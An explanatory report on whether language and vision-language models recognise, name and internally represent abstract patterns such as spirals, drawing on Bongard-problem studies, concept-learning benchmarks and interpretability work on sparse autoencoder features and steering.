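# Whether language models recognise and name abstract patterns such as spirals, and what this shows about their representations

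## What recognising, naming and representing a pattern mean

A spiral is a curve that winds around a fixed point while its distance from that point steadily grows or shrinks. People also use the word for things that aren't curves, such as a run of wage and price rises. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, may therefore receive a spiral as a drawing (many models now take images), as code, as a list of numbers, or as a story that never mentions the word. This raises three separate questions: whether the model treats these as cases of one pattern, whether it can name the pattern, and whether anything inside it corresponds to the name. Few experiments concern spirals themselves. Most of the evidence comes from other shapes, objects and relations, so we need to define recognising, naming and representing before we can learn much from the results.

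### One spiral in several forms

A pencil line that starts near the middle of a page and winds outward forms a spiral. The points (1,0), (0,2), (−3,0), (0,−4), (5,0) also form one, because each lies a quarter turn further round than the one before and one unit further from the centre. A story might describe a woman climbing a tower who faces north again after every sixteen steps, one floor higher. An economist might describe workers who win raises to keep up with prices and firms that then raise prices to cover the wages, so each round of bargaining starts from higher wages and prices.

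The flat curve has an exact definition. Polar coordinates locate a point by its distance r from a centre and its angle θ, and in these terms the simplest spiral, the Archimedean, is

r = a + bθ

Here a is the distance at the start and b is the growth per unit of angle. For the five points above, a is 1 and, with angles in radians, b is 2/π. A full turn adds 2πb, or 4 units, which is the gap between (1,0) and (5,0). In a logarithmic spiral, which many shells approximate, each full turn instead multiplies the distance by a fixed factor.

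Several figures resemble spirals but are not spirals. If b is zero, the curve stays at the same distance from the centre and forms a circle. In a set of concentric circles, a straight line from the centre crosses evenly spaced strokes, as it would in a spiral, but the rings are not connected, so tracing one for a full turn leads back to the starting point instead of one stroke further out. A small piece of either drawing can look the same, which matters for vision-language models (language models that take images) because they receive a picture as a grid of small patches. A helix, the shape of a coil spring, moves along an axis as it turns but stays at a constant distance from it.

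Most staircases that ordinary English calls "spiral" are helices in geometry. The drawing, the staircase and the wage story share a looser pattern than the formula describes, in which something keeps returning to the same position in a cycle, at a different level each time. The level is distance from the centre in the drawing, height in the staircase, and the general level of wages and prices in the economy. A helix fits this looser description fully but doesn't quite fit the formula, so an experimenter has to choose between the two before scoring any answers.

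Economists have not agreed on what counts as a wage-price spiral. Slides from the IMF (2023) state that there is "no clear definition" and cite a 1986 paper by Blanchard in which workers defend their real wages and firms defend their markups. In *Wage-Price Spirals*, Alvarez, Bluedorn and colleagues (2022) counted past episodes, requiring only that consumer prices accelerate and nominal wages rise in at least three of four consecutive quarters. Few of these episodes led to a sustained acceleration. In the Reserve Bank of Australia's *General Discussion of ‘Wage-Price Spirals’* (2023), one participant wanted to reserve the term for cases where wage growth caused higher inflation, while others accepted a sustained joint rise. The causal definition involves a cycle, but a joint rise involves only growth, with no turning, so a model that leaves a wage-price spiral out of a group of drawn spirals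 has not clearly made a mistake.

"A clockwise spiral" has no fixed meaning until someone states both the direction of travel and the direction of the vertical axis. On ordinary graph paper, where the vertical axis points up, the five points run anticlockwise from the centre outward. Read backwards, from (5,0) in to (1,0), the same points run clockwise. In SVG, a code that describes a picture by its shapes and coordinates, vertical coordinates increase downward from the top of the picture, so (0,2) lies below the centre and the outward path is clockwise. Even when both directions are stated, the list determines the spiral's handedness only if the path takes the short way round between points. A spiral that covers three quarters of a turn in the opposite direction each time also passes through all five.

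### Five abilities that can come apart

"The model recognises spirals" can mean at least five things. The least demanding is that it produces the word "spiral", which comes before "staircase" so often in English that a model could supply it from association alone. The second, which takes more, is that it sorts spirals from concentric circles, which it could do without naming either. The third is that it states the rule the sorted examples share, for instance that the distance from the centre grows as the angle grows. Bongard problems, puzzles with two groups of six small drawings, require the solver to state such a rule. The fourth and fifth are that it applies the rule, either by continuing the five points with (0,6) or by writing SVG coordinates that wind outward. A model could recite the formula but get the sixth point wrong, or continue the list correctly but call the result a zigzag.

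A model represents a pattern if it has an internal state that tracks the pattern. Good answers alone do not show that such a state exists, because a large enough store of memorised answers might produce them too. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes this rival explanation as a look-up table, which lists an output for each input. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so researchers can test this explanation by giving a model cases it cannot have stored.

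Yetman's example is an experiment on colour by Patel and Pavlick (2022). They gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the pairs had been shuffled at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every pairing was new but the relations between colours were unchanged, the model scored 36%, which memorised pairs cannot easily explain. Yetman treats such results as suggestive, not as proof of an inner representation. That seems right, because they show what the model can do but not how it does it. An equivalent test for spirals would be to move the spiral's centre to an unusual point such as (40, −7), or change the starting distance, and see whether the model still finds the next point in the list.

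### Three working tests of representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a "representation" of its input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this loose sense of the word from two stricter ones. In the loose sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or in a form that later processing could use. The strictest requires that the system actually use the information. A claim that a model "represents" spirals is hard to assess until its author has chosen one of these senses.

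Three working tests get at the stricter senses.

1. The state recurs when the surface changes. Whatever is active for the drawing should also be active for the list of points and for the woman in the tower.
2. The state is absent for near misses, such as circles, concentric rings and, on the narrow definition, helices.
3. Changing the state changes behaviour in a way that fits the pattern. If an experimenter removes it, the model should stop continuing the list outward.

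The need for near misses is clearest in terms of mutual information, the measure that Yetman uses for "carrying information":

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. If half the pictures in a set are spirals and half are plain squares, the uncertainty about which kind comes next is one bit. A state that is active for any nest of curved lines removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries one bit about "spiral". If the experimenter replaces the squares with concentric circles, the same state is active for every picture and carries no information about "spiral". The amount of information a state carries therefore depends on which other pictures are in the set.

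*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) tested whether a model distinguishes kinds of defective statement. Information about whether a statement was coherent increased from layer to layer, generalised to families of examples left out of the analysis, and predicted the model's verdict. But the model often labelled different defects "paradox". Its internal state seemed to track a general difficulty in reading a statement the ordinary way, and the paper stops short of claiming that the state represented impossibility. By the paper's standard, a state counts as a concept only if it also generalises to new systems of rules, holds across domains and models, and helps cause the judgment.

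Philosophers disagree on whether tests of this kind are enough. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could in principle be wrong about the property. The last condition is there because misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example involving the abstract relation of sameness, in which a small network wrongly marks two different inputs as the same, and this internal error helps explain its wrong answer. Yetman drops the condition because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who systematically misreads a correct map of Toronto will fail reliably, and one whose map is right only about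 the highways will do perfectly well on them. Yetman instead requires that the information support behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and that the state play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) explain a deeper objection that goes back to Jerry Fodor. Suppose a horse in bad light activates a state that dogs usually activate. One could say that the state means "dog" and is mistaken, or that it means "dog, or horse in bad light" and is correct. Correlation is not enough to determine which interpretation is right. A state that is active for spirals and occasionally for concentric rings raises the same problem. Testing near misses helps, since each one that fails to activate the state rules out one rival interpretation, but there are always others left to rule out.

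One family of theories answers Fodor by tying content to function: a state means what it has the function of indicating. In the classical versions, these functions come from evolution, so the states of language models have none. Nicholas Shea's less restrictive version allows functions to come from learning, provided the state reliably guides successful behaviour. Other accounts require more. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a system can match human language use in most respects and still lack representations in the sense that matters. The three tests do not settle this dispute, but they can show what a state responds to and what it does, and most of the practical questions about spirals depend on that.

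### Inside a language model, and the tools for looking

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A vision-language model converts the patches of an image into vectors of the same kind. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the vector that the model has computed at one layer for one position in the input is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of a layer as a sum (slightly simplified here):

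new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the vector at each position. Its attention part has several heads, which carry information from one position to another. In the list of points, a head could copy an earlier point's distance into the vector at the latest point's position. The model needs some such transfer to compare the two distances. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately.

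A single number in an activation, often called a neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that become active for a recognisable kind of content, such as eyes. The strength of a feature in a given activation is roughly how far the activation points in that direction. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts lie along straight directions as a useful approximation, with known exceptions. People use the word "feature" both for the direction inside the model and for the thing in the world that it represents, but a direction that represents spirals is not itself spiral-shaped. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want researchers to avoid confusing the two.

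Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find candidate features without anyone saying in advance what to look for. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation h as a much longer list z, nearly all zeros, and then tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard form its training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes a poor copy, the second punishes having much active at once, and λ sets the balance. Each entry in z corresponds to one direction in a large dictionary. The directions arrive without names. A person, or another model, looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and gives it a label, so "the spiral feature" is always somebody's interpretation of a set of examples.

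A researcher using a probe chooses which property to look for, usually by collecting activations for spirals and non-spirals and training a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that this does not show that the model uses that information. Representational similarity analysis tests, without a classifier, whether inputs that share a property also produce similar activations.

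A language model predicts the next token by using its last layer's activation to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same scoring step to an activation from a middle layer, which connects that activation to words. If "spiral" scored highly when the model was halfway through reading a list of coordinates, before it had written anything, that would suggest that the model links the coordinates to the name.

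These methods observe, and the third test calls for an intervention. Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model is running. A common recipe takes the average activation over examples with a property, subtracts the average over examples without it, and adds some multiple of the difference:

steered activation = h + αv

with v as the difference and α as the strength. Barez and colleagues describe its use on refusal, where researchers found a direction that strongly affects whether a model turns down a request. For spirals, v might come from lists of points that wind outward and lists that go round in a circle.

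*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes activation patching as replacing the output of one model component, at one position, with the value that component had on a different input. Suppose a model would continue the spiral list with (0,6), and would continue the circle (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0), (0,−1), (1,0) with (0,1). The experimenter copies the output of a single attention head from the circle run into the spiral run. If the answer moves from (0,6) towards (0,1), that head carries something the model uses to determine whether the distance grows. If the answer doesn't change, the experimenter tries the next head.

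## Finding the common pattern in a set of pictures

Solving a Bongard problem takes several of these abilities at once. Each problem has six black-and-white drawings on the left and six on the right. The left six share a property that none of the right six has, and the right six usually share an opposite property. The solver has to see what each drawing contains, find the two properties and put them into words. In problem 6, the left side has triangles and the right side has quadrilaterals. In problem 7, the figures on the left are tall and those on the right are wide. A single drawing isn't enough to identify the property, because a tall triangle would fit on the left side of either problem. The Russian scientist Mikhail Bongard devised a hundred of these puzzles in the 1960s, and problem 16 is about spirals.

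### A hundred puzzles, asked in several ways

*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models on all hundred Bongard problems. A fuller version in 2025 tested 20 human participants and eight models: o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and three models with downloadable weights. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are out of date. The design is still useful because it tests several things separately that a single score would combine.

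In the main task, a model saw all twelve drawings in one image and had to state a rule for each side. Each model tried each problem three times, and GPT-4o judged the answers by comparing them with a reference solution. On average, o1 solved 43 problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 30% of the problems, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash about a quarter, and the other four models between 6% and 15%.

The best human participant solved 68 of the hundred problems. Wüst and colleagues also report that 95 problems were solved by at least one participant and 66 by at least one model. The average participant solved 47%, barely more than o1. On problems about size, number and geometric concepts, o1 did better than the average person. For instance, it solved problem 12, which depends on whether the outline stretched around a figure is long or compact, in all three attempts, while only 3 of the 20 people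 did. Its overall deficit came from problems about spatial relations, where it scored 17% against the participants' 46%, and from problems about whether shapes are the same. The 2024 version had used an older set of human results, in which 13 people averaged 84% on 31 of the first 50 problems. The size of the gap between models and humans therefore depends a good deal on the choice of people and problems.

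When the same puzzles were posed as multiple-choice questions, o1's average rose to about 57 with all hundred rule pairs to choose from, and to 91 with ten. Wüst and colleagues saw a similar jump in their first version, and thought it unclear whether the models had grasped the rules or had merely found it easier to exclude the wrong ones. Excluding nine rules is much easier than finding one, since a model that notices only that every figure is a triangle or a quadrilateral can discard a rule about spirals without comparing the two sides.

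Two further tasks tested parts of the puzzle separately. In one, the model was given the correct rule and had to sort the drawings, one at a time, into the two sides. In the other, it saw all twelve drawings and proposed twenty candidate rules, and it succeeded if the right one was among them. The counts below are out of 100 problems. For stating the rule and for sorting, a model had to succeed in at least two of three attempts, which is why o1 has 44 here and not 43.

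| Model | Stated the rule | Sorted all twelve drawings | Right rule among twenty guesses | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44 | 24 | 72 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 52 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 24 | 53 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 30 | 46 | 11 |

One might expect a model that can state a rule to be able to apply it, but the successes overlapped surprisingly little. Wüst and colleagues sorted the overlaps into four types, shown here with o1's counts:

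- Type I: the model states the rule and sorts the drawings, but leaves the rule out of its twenty guesses (2 problems).
- Type II: it sorts the drawings and includes the rule among its guesses, but gives a wrong answer when it has to commit to one (6 problems).
- Type III: it states the rule and includes it among its guesses, but sorts some drawings wrongly (26 problems).
- Type IV: it succeeds at all three (14 problems).

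For more than half of the problems o1 solved, it could therefore name the rule but not apply it reliably. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models infer a likely rule from the overall look of the set, without checking it against each drawing. Some of these failures may instead come from the design of the task. Problem 14 separates figures with a large total line length from figures with a small one. On this problem, o1 stated the rule every time but sorted the drawings with 50% accuracy, which is chance. But "large" only has meaning by comparison, and the sorting task showed one drawing at a time.

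With twenty guesses, a model could also get some rules right by luck. Many of the rules concern size, number or familiar shapes, which a model could list without looking closely. Running the task with no picture would show how much of the 72 came from such guesses.

Another objection is that the models may have seen the puzzles before, since Bongard's drawings and their solutions have been on the web for years. Wüst and colleagues used a less widely distributed, high-resolution copy of the drawings, but they accept that the problems may still be in the training data. Memorised answers would raise scores, so they can't explain the low ones, but they could explain some of the successes. This applies particularly to cases where a model gave the right rule and then failed to apply it, because someone who has read the answer to a puzzle can repeat it without looking at the drawings.

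Problem 8 shows a different kind of failure. The figures are on the right side of the frame in one group and on the left in the other, and 18 of the 20 people solved the problem. When Wüst and colleagues supplied the rule, seven of the eight models sorted every drawing correctly. Yet no model included the rule among its twenty guesses, and o1 failed the open question all three times. These models could evidently detect where a figure was, but they did not generate position as a candidate rule.

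### Problem 16 and the claim about spirals

The abstract of the published version, by Wüst and colleagues, gives "simple spirals" as an example of a concept that may seem trivial to people but is difficult for the models. The plain-language summary of *Bongard in Wonderland* goes further and lists recognising a spiral among the things the models struggle with. This claim is based on the result for problem 16.

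According to The On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems' entry *BP16 Clockwise spiraling curve vs. counter-clockwise spiraling curve*, all twelve drawings in the problem are spiralling curves that never cross themselves, though some may be wiggly or have corners. The two sides differ only in the direction of the turn, so a model could recognise and name every drawing as a spiral and still fail to find the rule.

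None of the eight models included the right rule among its twenty guesses, and o1 got the open question wrong in every attempt. Only 5 of the 20 human participants solved the problem. When the models had to say which way a single spiral turned, their accuracy ranged from 44% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL answered "clockwise" for every drawing in every attempt.

The word "clockwise" may cause part of the difficulty, because its meaning depends on the direction in which a curve is traced. The encyclopedia calls the left-hand group clockwise, while a well-known list of solutions calls the same group counterclockwise. A judge that compares answers with one fixed solution could therefore reject a correct observation because the model traced the curves the other way. This ambiguity cannot explain the sorting results, though, because a model that saw the directions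 correctly but used the opposite convention would get nearly every drawing wrong, rather than give all twelve the same label and score 50%. The models apparently did not perceive the direction, or could not connect it to the two words.

The results were different when the models chose from a list of possible rule pairs. Given all hundred pairs, o1 picked the right one for problem 16 in all three attempts, GPT-4o in two and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one. Given ten options, at least five of the eight models were right every time, including Qwen2-VL, which had called every spiral clockwise. The most likely explanation is that a model that cannot tell the directions apart can still see that the drawings are spirals and choose the option that mentions spirals. This suggests that several of these models did connect a drawn spiral with its name, although the experiment is often cited as evidence that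 models cannot recognise spirals.

These results do not show whether the models would have produced the word "spiral" themselves. The question about single drawings already contained the word, and the supplement records how each model labelled each drawing but not the wording of its answers to problem 16. A proper test of recognition would compare spirals with similar shapes that aren't spirals, and would not use the word in the question.

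The models had similar trouble with problem 55, where each figure has a cavity and a small circle beside it. The solver must decide whether the circle is to the left or right of the cavity as seen from inside the figure, but the models' answers followed the circle's position on the page. In both problems, a mark's position on the page is not enough to determine the answer, because the same mark can count as left or right, or clockwise or counterclockwise, depending on the rest of the figure.

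### Whether seeing or reasoning fails

Wüst and colleagues conclude that perception is a key reason for the failures. Problem 16 fits this conclusion, since the models could not sort spirals even when they knew the rule. Problem 8 is an exception, because the models sorted its drawings almost perfectly but never found the rule. Małkiński and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, remade the concepts of such puzzles with real-world images to test whether models do badly because sparse black-and-white diagrams look little like the photographs that make up much of their training data. They found that the unfamiliar style did not account for the weak scores, which they attributed to a general limitation in abstract visual reasoning.

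A more direct way to separate seeing from reasoning is to give the model accurate descriptions instead of pictures. If it succeeds with the descriptions but fails with the pictures, the trouble probably lies in what it extracts from the pictures. Vaishnav and Tammet (2026), in *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, did this with Bongard-LOGO, a set of 12,000 computer-generated puzzles in the style of Bongard's. Each puzzle has six examples that fit a rule, six that don't, and a thirteenth picture that the model must assign to one group, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A short program of pen movements, such as lines and arcs with their angles, produced each picture, so they could give a language model the programs instead. In such a program, a square-cornered spiral might be a series of equal turns with longer and longer lines between them,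 so the model receives the growth as numbers and doesn't have to see it.

On 2,000 of these puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 49.8% and 50.2% when given the pictures. Twelve language models that read the programs instead averaged 78.1% on puzzles where the rule is a sequence of strokes, 68.8% on puzzles about basic shapes and their combinations, and 61.0% on puzzles with shapes designed by people. One of them, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, reached 96.2% on the stroke sequences. Plain English descriptions of the pen movements worked about as well as the programs. Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that models represent pictures poorly but reason adequately once they have the structure.

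The comparison is weaker than it looks because the models changed along with the input. Vaishnav and Tammet report both conditions for the four models that accept images as well as text. These four averaged 62.6%, 57.1% and 57.5% on the three kinds of puzzle when given only pictures, and 62.4%, 55.3% and 58.2% when given all thirteen programs and the picture of the thirteenth figure. So the programs brought no clear gain when the same models did both tasks. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the programs either, because the extra picture may have distracted the models. It remains unclear how much of the headline difference comes from the programs and how much from the choice of models.

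Two controls tested how the models used the programs. When Vaishnav and Tammet scrambled the order of the pen movements in the thirteenth program, accuracy on stroke sequences fell from 78.1% to 58.0%, so the models were using the order and not just counting which movements occurred. When they instead shuffled the twelve examples between the two groups, which destroys the rule, accuracy fell only to 70.6%. If the models had been contrasting the groups, accuracy should have dropped close to chance. A model that checked whether the thirteenth program resembled any example marked as positive would still do fairly well, because some of the genuine positive examples remain in that group after shuffling. Some of the models' success with programs may therefore come from matching text rather than finding a rule.

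Another approach is to use tasks that need hardly any reasoning. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions of the kinds found in children's books and developmental tests, such as finding the odd one out, matching a shadow to its object or following a line through a tangle. Two experts checked that each answer depended on looking and not on language or cultural knowledge. Adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the models available that January, averaged 49.7%. In a pilot study, it scored about 20 points below six-year-olds.

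The line-following questions are the most relevant to spirals. When asked to match the ends of tangled lines, adults scored 89.5%, GPT-5.2 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 13.2%. Chen and colleagues describe models losing track of a curve at a crossing. Spirals such as those in problem 16 have no crossings, so they should be easier to follow, but a viewer still has to follow the curve to find which way it turns or to tell it from a set of closed rings. A model that relies on the general look of nested curved lines would recognise something spiral-like but fail at both tasks.

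The questions still required answers in words, and a model might see a path correctly but be unable to describe it. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the questions for image and video generators, which could draw the route or circle the odd one out. The generators showed promise on tracking and on fine differences, which the other models found hard, but they weren't reliable. Part of the low score may come from having to put what a model sees into words.

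### Four stages, tested one at a time

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) is the most recent study and the one that separates the stages most carefully. Its title comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which someone says an unknown word, "gavagai", in the presence of a rabbit, and the listener can't tell whether it refers to the rabbit, part of it or some other property of the scene. In the study's test, the model sees one picture that is an example of an unnamed concept and one to five that are not, and must decide whether further pictures are examples of it.

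The pictures show animals that each combine a shape, a skin texture and a set of markings, for instance a cat with sheep's wool and tiger stripes. Let V(I) be the set of attributes in a picture I, and let I⁺ be the positive example. The definitions that remain possible after the model has seen the negative examples are

H = { h ⊆ V(I⁺) : h ≠ ∅ and h ⊈ V(I⁻) for every negative example I⁻ }

The woolly striped cat initially fits seven candidate patterns: each attribute alone, each pair, and all three together. Adding a woolly striped dog as a negative example rules out "woolly", "striped" and "woolly and striped". The four remaining candidates all include "cat". If the candidates are also limited to single attributes, only "cat" is left.

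Ogata and colleagues built 1,809 such puzzles, each with two further pictures that fit the concept and six that don't. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the fitting pictures and on the others, so guessing gives 0.5. They tested two current commercial models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which scored 0.904 and 0.886 when they were told the three kinds of attribute and that only one mattered. When they were given only the labelled pictures, their scores fell to 0.748 and 0.714.

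Ogata and colleagues take this drop as a sign that even strong models have trouble working out which kinds of rule to consider, which also seems to be what went wrong in problem 8. But they point out that, with the bare instructions, "woolly cat" is as consistent with the examples as "cat", and each fitting test picture shares only one attribute with the original. A model that settled on "woolly cat" would reject all eight test pictures and score 0.5 without making a logical mistake. So some of the drop may be due to the ambiguity of the question.

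To find where errors arise, Ogata and colleagues ran sixteen open-weight models under four conditions. The models worked from the pictures, from their own written lists of the attributes in each picture, from correct lists, or with the correct rule supplied. The difference between the model's own lists and the correct ones measures what it loses in seeing. The difference between correct lists and the correct rule measures what it loses in working out the rule. The largest model of each family gave these results:

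| Model | Pictures | Own attribute lists | Correct lists | Correct rule | Lost in seeing | Lost in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.617 | 0.681 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.129 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.659 | 0.714 | 0.777 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.223 |

These three models score similarly on the pictures but have quite different weaknesses. InternVL3.5 reasons almost perfectly from a correct list but often gets the list wrong. Qwen3-VL loses far more in reasoning than in seeing. Whether a vision-language model fails more at seeing or at reasoning therefore depends on the model, and within the InternVL3.5 family it also depends on size. The smaller versions lose more in reasoning, and most of the larger ones lose more in seeing. All three models also did better from their own written lists than directly from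 the pictures. Writing down what is in each picture seems to let the model use information it otherwise would not.

In a related procedure, Ogata and colleagues had a model first propose candidate attributes, then eliminate those ruled out by the negative examples, and finally apply the rest, with a separate call for each step. With no hints about the kinds of attribute, this raised Qwen3-VL 32B's score from 0.551 to 0.693, while asking it to think step by step within a single answer raised it only to 0.595. Wüst and colleagues had suggested such a multi-stage approach for the Bongard problems where a model could list the right rule and sort the drawings but gave the wrong answer when asked for the rule directly.

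The commercial models were not tested under the four conditions, but their scores differed by attribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.962 when the answer was shape and 0.820 when it was markings, and GPT-6.1 Terra showed nearly the same difference. The positive example, the test pictures and the logic of elimination were the same for all three kinds of attribute, so much of this difference probably comes from perception or from a habit of considering shape first.

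The attributes in this test have ordinary names, such as "tiger stripes", and each is visible in one part of an animal's skin or outline. A spiral depends on a relation that holds along a whole curve, so good scores here do not guarantee good scores on spirals. Ogata and colleagues also included a harder set, with photographs of 297 species that biologists have formally described since 2025. The names and descriptions of these species are unlikely to appear widely in training data, which largely answers the objection about memorised puzzles. When the negative examples were only distant relatives from the same phylum, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975. When they came from the same genus, it scored 0.757 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.762. Ogata and colleagues tried the three-call procedure on the open-weight models, and it brought little or no improvement within a genus. This is what one would expect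 if those models were missing the fine details that distinguish close relatives, many of which have no established name.

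## Drawings written as text: one feature across ASCII art, SVG code and prose

The puzzle studies examined only models' answers. In *Visual Features Across Modalities* (October 2025), Tarng, Goel and Kauvar at Anthropic looked inside a model for a state that different forms of the same thing share. They studied drawings given to the model as text, either as SVG code or as ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture. They found single features that were active for eyes in an ASCII face, eyes in SVG code and prose about eyes. None of the drawings was a spiral, and the model received none of them as images. Processing images might involve different circuits.

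### From a smiley face to a dog

The researchers had Claude produce simple smiley faces in both formats and removed every comment or description that might identify the face or its parts. They gave these faces to Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and read its activations with an SAE trained on a middle layer. One feature was active on the @ signs used as eyes in the ASCII face, on the code for the small circles used as eyes in the SVG face, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. These inputs have almost no characters in common, so similar spelling cannot explain the match.

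The two @ signs activated the feature only when earlier lines suggested a head. One underscore for the top and slashes for the forehead were enough. In SVG, a circle for the face had to come first. When the researchers kept the whole face but moved the text for the eyes above the rest, the feature no longer activated.

This happens because the model computes the activation at each position only from the text up to that point. If the eyes come first, the model has not yet processed a face to relate them to. For the same reason, the missing activation cannot be due to SVG painting later shapes over earlier ones, even though a filled face would hide eyes written before it.

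Tarng and colleagues then tested a larger model, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before its training as an assistant), on a drawing of a dog. They found features for many body parts, including the same eye, nose and mouth features that were active on the ASCII face. The features overlapped, but each was strongest on the matching body part. When the researchers rearranged the four circles that formed the dog's eyes, only the circle they moved to the top, before the torso, lost activation.

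A feature for "mouth and lips" was most active on the curve of the dog's jowl. When the researchers moved the mouth and tail curves away from the eyes, the feature became most active on the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle. They compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds. They don't know whether the collar's shape or its closeness to the eyes caused the change. As with Fodor's horse, it is unclear whether the feature represents mouths and was wrongly active on the collar, or represents anything mouth-like near a pair of eyes.

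A dog drawn by a person gave similar results, except that its nose, which came before its eyes in the code, activated no nose feature until the researchers moved it after them. The features therefore seem to track what a shape is likely to be, given the shapes before it. It is less clear how much they depend on the shape's own details, because the study describes the "eyes" feature as sensitive to the colour of SVG circles but later describes such features as resilient to colour changes, and gives no measurements that would reconcile the two.

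### Turning a smile into a frown

A feature that is active on a smile may not help to produce one. To test this, Tarng and colleagues gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the unlabelled code of a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. The mouth in that code is a quadratic Bézier curve, which three points define:

B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2t(1 − t)P₁ + t²P₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from P₀ = (30,60) to P₂ = (70,60), while P₁ = (50,80) pulls its middle to a vertical coordinate of 70. In SVG, that puts the middle below the ends, so the mouth smiles. Changing only the 80 to 60 would make the mouth a straight line, and changing it to 40 would make the mouth frown.

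Without steering, the model copied the face and placed the smile slightly lower. The researchers searched for features active on ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes or cats, and steered with those. When they steered negatively with a "say smile" feature, the model drew a frowning face. At about half that strength, it drew a straight mouth. The same feature also turned the ASCII smile into a frown. Adding a "say cat" feature produced ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and adding a "say wrinkles" feature produced wrinkles, while the drawings kept the bold colours and round shapes of the original.

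Because the researchers found these features through prose, their effect on coordinates is good evidence that the model connects the word with the geometry. It is less clear why negative steering produced a frown. Subtracting enough of a feature pushes the activation past the point where the feature is absent, and the reversed direction may have a meaning of its own. Alternatively, a frown may be the most likely mouth once the model is steered away from smiles.

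### Responding to a thing and saying it

Tarng and colleagues distinguish perceptual features, which are active on text about a concept, from motor features, which make the model more likely to write about that concept next. The motor feature "say smile" was active just before the smile in the ASCII face. They report that motor features worked better for steering, but they give no figures.

An SAE allows for this difference because each entry in its dictionary has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly a given activation turns the entry on, and the decoder vector is what the entry adds to the rebuilt activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. Steering adds the decoder vector, which may promote different words from those the feature's label suggests.

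Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference in two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. For each feature they applied the logit lens to the decoder vector and listed the 20 tokens it most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate it that are also on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and greatly increased the feature. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list and computed

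P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank among possible next tokens, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the amount by which steering raises P.

One feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues increased it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". Another feature, which promotes "hair", had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When it was increased by a suitable amount, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few of the 6,800 sampled features scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between.

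Choosing features by output score improved steering, though by less than the headline figure of two to three times may suggest. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the published score for SAEs at one layer of the larger model was 0.191. Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 at that layer without filtering features, and 0.546 after discarding those with low output scores. At a second layer, the filter raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1 at both layers.

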